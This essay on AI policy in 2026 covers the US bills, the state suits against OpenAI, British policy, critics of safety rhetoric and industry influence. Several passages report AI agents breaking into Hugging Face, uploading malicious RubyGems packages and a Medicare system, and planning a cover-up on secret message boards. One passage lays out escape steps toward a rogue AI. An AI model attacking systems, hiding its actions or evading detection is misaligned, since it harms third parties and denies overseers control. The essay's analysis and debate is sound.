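The SAFE AI Act also has the most ambitious liability rule, which would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties such as Hugging Face. The rule would be less help to the households that lost their rent money or the applicants whom the hiring software marked down, because the software worked as designed in both cases. A lawyer could try to describe either result as an unintended action, but the rule is clearly written for runaway agents.

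The range of proposed remedies had therefore widened a good deal since 2025. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had left California with a law that relies mainly on disclosure, and two years later members of Congress were proposing licences, resident inspectors, liability and limits on the pace of research. These bills suggest that talking about safety can lead governments beyond testing and transparency. The range of harms addressed did not widen in the same way. All three bills are about frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act's July text covers only mass casualties and very large losses.

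Frontier safety and present harms are most directly connected through state law. Many of the rules that protect people from chatbots and automated decisions are state rules, so a federal safety law that overrode them would narrow policy in practice. ArcaMax reported that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill limited the override to three functions and left states free to regulate how people use AI. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. That change may have lost the FRONTIER Act some support. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, had not joined the revised one, though Trahan said they were still talking.

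None of these bills had become law by early December. Trump opposed federal legislation, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles that a House task force had laid out, and that consensus was "elusive". A new Congress convenes in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats won the midterm elections and will control that Congress, which improves the bills' chances of getting a vote but not of getting the president's signature. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

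### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida had sued in June, before the Hugging Face hack came up in Congress. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

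In these suits, "safety" means consumer protection, as it does in California's chatbot laws. The suits concern harm that individuals have already suffered, and the judges who decide them can order a company to pay or to change its conduct. If the states win, the suits will therefore bind OpenAI more firmly than the accord does. They also show that present harms still received attention while Washington was preoccupied with rogue agents. But a lawsuit about misleading the public can address only some harms, and it would not help the shop managers replaced by hiring software, because nobody deceived them.

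According to Duball, the Hugging Face hack also led to a class action in San Francisco, brought by the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow. They allege that the breach violated California's computer fraud law and that OpenAI can't use its models' autonomy as a defense. If a court agrees, developers would face part of the liability proposed in the SAFE AI Act, even without a new federal law.

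Anthropic warned investors of this risk in the prospectus for its public share offering, which cited "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. A company in that position might reasonably prefer a statute that spells out its duties, even a fairly demanding one, to years of uncertain litigation.

### Britain decides what to regulate first

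Three years after making safety the subject of the first summit, Britain had trouble deciding what to do about it. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told his party's conference in the autumn that when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, it would put AI "centre stage" and develop a global code to capture AI's benefits while being realistic about its risks. He had also brought the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, into the cabinet.

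At the same conference, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Lawyers Breese consulted thought he had overstated the law. John Buyers of the firm CMS said a developer may train a model on its own material or on material it has licensed, so the main obstacle is expense. Training on unlicensed work may infringe copyright, but this usually leads to a civil claim by the owner. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the closest British test case, in which the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place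 in Britain.

Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harm, such as damage to mental health. The two do compete for parliamentary time, since a government can fit only so many bills into a year, but in the autumn of 2026 the government was not choosing one over the other. Narayan held back on the grounds that existing law already dealt with the most extreme danger. That is a reason not to legislate on superintelligence, but it doesn't support legislating on anything else. The copyright law he relied on protects authors and photographers, and any safety it provides is a side effect. It does not cover a model that an American company trains in the United States and sells to a British benefits office, or an agent that attacks a British government website from abroad.

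## The dispute over who defines the danger, August to December 2026

After the break-ins, politicians and campaigners found it much easier to agree that AI was dangerous than to agree on what the danger was. Many safety researchers took the break-ins as a warning of worse to come. Critics of the industry blamed badly run companies, and objected that politicians were still asking those companies' executives which dangers to fear.

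### Warnings as a way to avoid rules

Geoff Mulgan, who ran the British government's Strategy Unit under Tony Blair, made this objection most fully in *The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026). To raise money, AI executives have to tell investors that the technology will transform the world. But if it will, few people would want private companies to be in charge of it. Mulgan thinks executives deal with this contradiction through seven moves:

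- Distract: fund interesting but low-impact projects, such as university ethics centres or tests of models, usually in place of laws.
- Amplify: issue vague statements about the end of humanity, which draw attention away from facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright.
- Mystify: talk about AI as if it were magic.
- Feint: call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private.
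- Co-opt: get sympathetic people into key posts in Washington, Brussels and London.
- Threaten: warn governments that investment will go elsewhere.
- Block: oppose any public institution strong enough to challenge the companies.

The Bletchley summit is his main example of distraction. He considers the British institute's testing important but thinks it covers "only a tiny fraction" of AI's risks. He also says that about 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington and that the industry spent an estimated $40 million or more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

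These figures support the charges of feinting and blocking better than the charge of distraction, since an industry this rich would employ lobbyists whatever its executives said about extinction. Mulgan also lists ethics centres beside safety tests, so companies can use the word "ethics" as well as "safety". He treats the open letters on AI risk as one series of empty gestures, starting with a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico attended by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. But in 2023 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training their best models, which is hard to describe as an industry tactic.

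Paul Barrett makes a narrower case in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace of AI development, and Sam Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the idea. Barrett calls such warnings a "misdirection play". He says the executives talk as if preventing the danger were somebody else's job, and ask for national or global rules that could take years. Meanwhile, they could tighten their own testing and stop experimental models from reaching other people's servers. Barrett writes that if Amodei thinks AI companies must slow down, he should slow down his own.

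Amodei has a reasonable answer on pace, which is the public-good argument for common rules. A company that slows down alone bears the whole burden while its rivals carry on. Barrett's criticism is strongest on containment, where that argument doesn't apply because Anthropic and OpenAI can keep their own agents out of a stranger's computer without a competitor's cooperation.

Barrett accepts the safety frame. He writes "by all means, let's put safety first", and argues that rules against cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud are also the best preparation for anything worse. He would welcome vigorous self-regulation, which lawmakers could then write into law. Mulgan trusts companies less. He knows of no powerful technology for which self-regulation was enough, and would let companies test one another's models only if they were backed by a public authority.

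### AI Now and established risk assessment

The AI Now Institute treats the dispute as a question of evidence. In a November WIRED article, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real concerns about AI safety from unsubstantiated claims of extinction, according to the institute's summary. She pointed to risk assessment as an existing field with its own standards and methods.

Risk assessors in industries such as rail and chemicals start with a particular system and setting. They list what could go wrong, trace the events that would lead to each accident, and estimate its probability and severity from failure records, tests and engineering knowledge. If they judge the risk intolerable, they add protections. In the benefits office, an assessor could list "payment stops before the claimant sees the message" as a hazard and recommend a telephone call.

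By contrast, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, as *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports. This is one expert's judgement. Nobody can check it against a record of past failures, and engineers can't use it to work out what to repair.

But risk assessors also deal with disasters that have never happened. Nuclear engineers estimated the odds of rare accidents by breaking them into steps and studying each one. For a rogue AI, the steps might be escaping a test environment, avoiding detection, gaining money and computing power, and doing damage that people can't stop. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about the early steps, but there is still no comparable evidence about the last one. According to Futrelle, some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack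 on Hugging Face and planned a cover-up on secret message boards they had built.

The estimate also depends on whether the four steps are independent. If they are, and each has a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all four is one in 10,000. If the skill that gets an agent through one step also gets it through the rest, the chance is closer to one in ten. Established methods therefore support neither a confident figure of 10 per cent nor treating the risk as zero.

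AI Now also disputes who was at fault. Its researcher Boyan Milanov told the New York Times that companies were responsible for failing to follow standard cybersecurity practice. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh similarly argues that the Hugging Face incident was a chain of poor human decisions and not a rogue AI escaping. It could have been both, since managers decided how closely to watch the tests, but nobody told the agents to build message boards and hide what they were doing. Blaming managers leads to security rules and liability, while blaming the agents' behaviour leads to alignment research. Congress could reasonably fund the research and impose the rules.

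The institute does its own research on safety and security, including *Double Agents*, a July report on the cyber risks of AI agents that defend computer systems. Its broader complaint is about the business model. Its co-director, Amba Kak, discussed this in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), after Meta agreed to pay states at least $12 billion over claims that it had designed addictive products it knew could harm children. Kak said that fines come after the harm, and that rules should "go to the root cause of the business model". This goes further than adding bias or fraud to a list of hazards, because a company could pass every safety test and still, on Kak's view, make its money in a way that governments ought to restrict.

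The campaign group AlgorithmWatch holds a milder version of the same position. It takes long-term risks seriously, but thinks governance suffers when superintelligence gets too much attention while highly capable models already need rules.

### The demand for public control

Mackenzie Austin is more concerned with who decides than with which harms count. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) opens with Altman's remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin writes that nobody elected Altman to make that trade.

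Austin's best evidence is the order of events around the White House accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) quietly opened an investigation into AI's possible harms to consumers. President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. Then he invited their executives to lunch, and they signed the accord. The next morning the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, revealed that he was investigating several of the signatories, and days later Trump appointed him to the task force that manages the government's dealings with them. Congress had no part in this, and companies could not tell from these events which safety measures the administration would praise and which it would punish.

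Austin also dislikes the companies' alternative, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate incident reports and tests before release. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers police themselves. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees that body, and nobody would oversee the AI authority.

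She cites three poll results to show that officials are ignoring the public:

| What Americans support | Share |
|---|---|
| Immediate federal regulation of AI | 57% |
| A pause in AI development and data centre construction, so that safeguards can be put in place | 63% |
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development | 86% |

The figures are good evidence that people want stricter rules, but weaker evidence that they want to help write them. The question about a pause also covers two things at once, so a person worried about electricity bills and a person worried about extinction could both have said yes. The highest figure is for safety standards, so if these polls are right, the public that critics want to include in policymaking would ask for safety, whatever else it wanted.

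Austin wants AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable. One way to achieve this is the citizens' assembly that the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its independence would protect it from lobbying, but no one would enforce its decisions unless governments agreed in advance to follow them.

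The People's AI Assembly, held in New York on 19 October, was a rally, not an assembly in Landemore's sense. AI Now organised it with More Perfect Union, a media group that focuses on workers. The queue went around the block, and the crowd, which included students, parents and some technology workers, booed a video of AI executives, according to *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* (Yildirim, 2026). The writer Naomi Klein, who spoke there, later told Democracy Now! that resistance to AI is "really a resistance to oligarch power" (*When the Bubble Bursts*, 2026).

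The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, complained that talk of an arms race with China pushes aside "any of the humanistic concern". His proposals were more specific than most of what national leaders had offered. New York's governor had already paused new data centres that use more than 50 megawatts, pending an environmental review. Mamdani backed a bill to lower that limit to 20 megawatts and to set energy and labour standards for centres above 5 megawatts. His administration had also banned AI chatbots for a year in schools up to eighth grade, a measure that, like the data-centre rules, does not require testing what a model can do.

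AI companies say that antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, also stops them from coordinating on safety. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, replied that nobody needs an antitrust exemption "to make sure your products are not hacking other governments". She is right about hacking, for the same reason Barrett's argument works there. An agreement among competitors to slow down is a harder case, because it looks much like the deals to limit output that antitrust law exists to prevent.

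Speakers at the rally were not all on one side of the old divide. Mamdani himself had voiced alarm about AI a month earlier, though *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* (Edwards, 2026) found him vague about what the city could do.

### A hearing at New York City Council

On 5 October the full New York City Council held a rare joint hearing on the dangers of AI. The speaker, Julie Menin, called it after warnings from the industry, and invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google. It is one of the few specific meetings that critics could cite as having an agenda set by talk of extinction.

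DSA Tech Action, the technology group of the city's Democratic Socialists of America, objected in *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026) that the council was giving executives "the spotlight" and had produced weak bills. It urged residents to testify about harms they already knew, such as police facial recognition, software that screens CVs or monitors staff, prices that change with a customer's data, and rising electricity costs. The group's protest notice, New York City DSA's *Rally* (2026), added that the council already had bills before it that would protect people from such harms.

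The companies do not seem to have wanted much attention. According to the same notice, only Meta sent someone without the threat of a subpoena. They also made little of the opportunity, judging by *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing* (McDonough, 2026). Anyone could testify in person, by video or in writing, so the hearing also let the socialists present their own list. The socialists were right that fear of extinction, rather than years of complaints about surveillance, had brought the full council together. To show displacement, they would also need to show that councillors had delayed one of the earlier bills to make time for the new ones.

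### What the break-ins settled

In The Nation, a left-wing magazine, David Futrelle replies to people who had dismissed AI risk. His advice is to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". He describes a series of attacks that followed the one on Hugging Face, including an attack on RubyGems, a library of code that software companies rely on. Researchers said OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, while OpenAI called their actions "benign". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

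The incidents disprove the claim that loss of control exists only in science fiction. They don't show that extinction is likely, and Futrelle himself notes that the agents were not superhumanly intelligent. They also don't refute Barrett or Khlaaf, who both accept that AI is already dangerous.

Some writers treat the danger as a sales pitch. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Stephen Messer's Fortune commentary, *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026), says that everyone selling this story "is selling you something", and looks forward to "the most magical age in human history". Barrett also suspects the executives' motives, but wants Congress to regulate them. The same suspicion can therefore support either strict rules or cheerful indifference, and it doesn't settle which is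 right.

The historian Rutger Bregman used to side with the sceptics. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026), he says he changed his mind because people who called AI a con and expected progress to stall had been wrong for a decade, while a small group of alarmed experts had been right. That record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI is about to stop improving, but a weaker reason to accept forecasts of extinction, because predicting that models will become more capable is different from predicting how they will affect people.

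Samrat X and Sharma (2026) take a middle position in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, arguing that the executives' warnings may be self-serving but that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. That seems right, because a self-serving warning can still be true, as it would have been if a tobacco company had warned about lung cancer to keep out competitors.

### Who pays for the backlash

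People linked to the AI industry spend money and effort attacking talk of safety, which is odd if such talk serves AI companies. Tyler Johnston examined these attacks for the newsletter Model Republic in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). The attacks surged after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts that drew 173 million views.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identify dozens of accounts criticising safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is a project of the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine spiked after Coxon resigned. Much of the activity came from overlapping groups of accounts with ties to the White House, to the political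 organisations Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this advocacy.

Johnston chose accounts because they had spread the message, so his data can't show what share of all critics have such ties. Similar posts at the same time may also reflect a shared reaction to the news rather than a plan. He found that some commentators with no known links to the industry posted heavily, and that a few on the left dismiss safety fears as hype. He acknowledges that well-funded groups promote the opposite message and says they deserve scrutiny too.

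Election spending over AI had already begun. In June, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) described a "brutal (and super-expensive)" fight over AI centered on Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress.

The attackers claimed, among other things, that safety advocates were working, knowingly or not, to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Left-wing critics of the industry had been saying something similar since 2023. In 2026 people with ties to the industry were using the claim to argue against regulation altogether.

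Smaller companies and developers of open models object, for practical reasons, to some rules that the largest developers favour. Suppose audits and paperwork cost $5 million a year. That would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion, but 10 per cent for one with $50 million, the revenue at which the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties can begin. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download can't switch off copies on other people's computers, so a law requiring a kill switch is much harder for them to obey than for a company that runs its models only on its own servers.

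The other part of the explanation is that warnings and rules affect companies differently. Talk of AI's enormous power may impress investors, but a law that lets officials block a release costs companies money. A company, or an investor with shares in many of them, could therefore benefit from the warnings while paying to prevent such a law. This explanation contradicts the idea that safety talk is a harmless distraction, since opponents of regulation would have little reason to attack the people giving warnings if those warnings reliably led nowhere.

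Safety advocates were also turning against the company most associated with their cause. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, organised another statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promises to pause on its own, which is close to what Barrett wanted it to do.

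Anthropic's chief executive had signed the 2023 statement, so the company and these campaigners, once allies, now disagreed on this point. The new statement's signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they probably had different reasons for signing. Even so, an organisation that existed to serve the leading companies would have been very unlikely to attack one of them shortly before that company sold shares to the public.

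### Invention, exploitation and influence

The claim that AI safety serves companies' interests combines three claims that need different evidence: that companies invented the concern, that they exploit it, and that they shape the remedies.

Ball's version, that the industry created the story, is the weakest, because philosophers and donors outside the industry built up the concern. Industry figures joined early, as the Puerto Rico meeting shows. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave the danger of badly built AI as a reason for starting their companies, so the fear helped produce those two companies. Coxon's resignation and the November statement show that companies don't control what people say about the danger.

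The claim that companies exploit the concern has moderate support. Barrett cites the journalist Brian Merchant's account of "doom marketing", in which executives exaggerate AI's power to do good or harm in order to attract investment and impress customers. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 80 of its 261 pages to risks, including existential ones, while the company seeks a valuation above $2 trillion. But a prospectus is poor evidence of marketing, because a company that hides a serious risk from investors could be sued. Companies plainly benefit from looking powerful, but whether they issue warnings for that purpose must mostly be inferred from the gap between what executives say and what they do. Mulgan's charge of feinting is easier to test than the rest, since researchers could compare a company's public proposals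 with the amendments its lobbyists request.

The evidence that companies shape the remedies is much stronger. Görgen reports that Amodei dined with Trump two days before the accord, and the next day gave the Senate majority leader, John Thune, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. The accord leaves companies to police themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing the planned standards body since July and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would decide how companies report incidents. OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in in August, told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, and then left it off a list of incidents it published. Görgen adds that governments of poorer countries had no part in these meetings.

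The companies' access to politicians does not guarantee the results they want, and some of the bills in Congress would grant powers that several companies oppose. But only the accord is in effect. Congress could still give an agency like the Securities and Exchange Commission authority over the AI companies' standards body and the power to receive every incident report.
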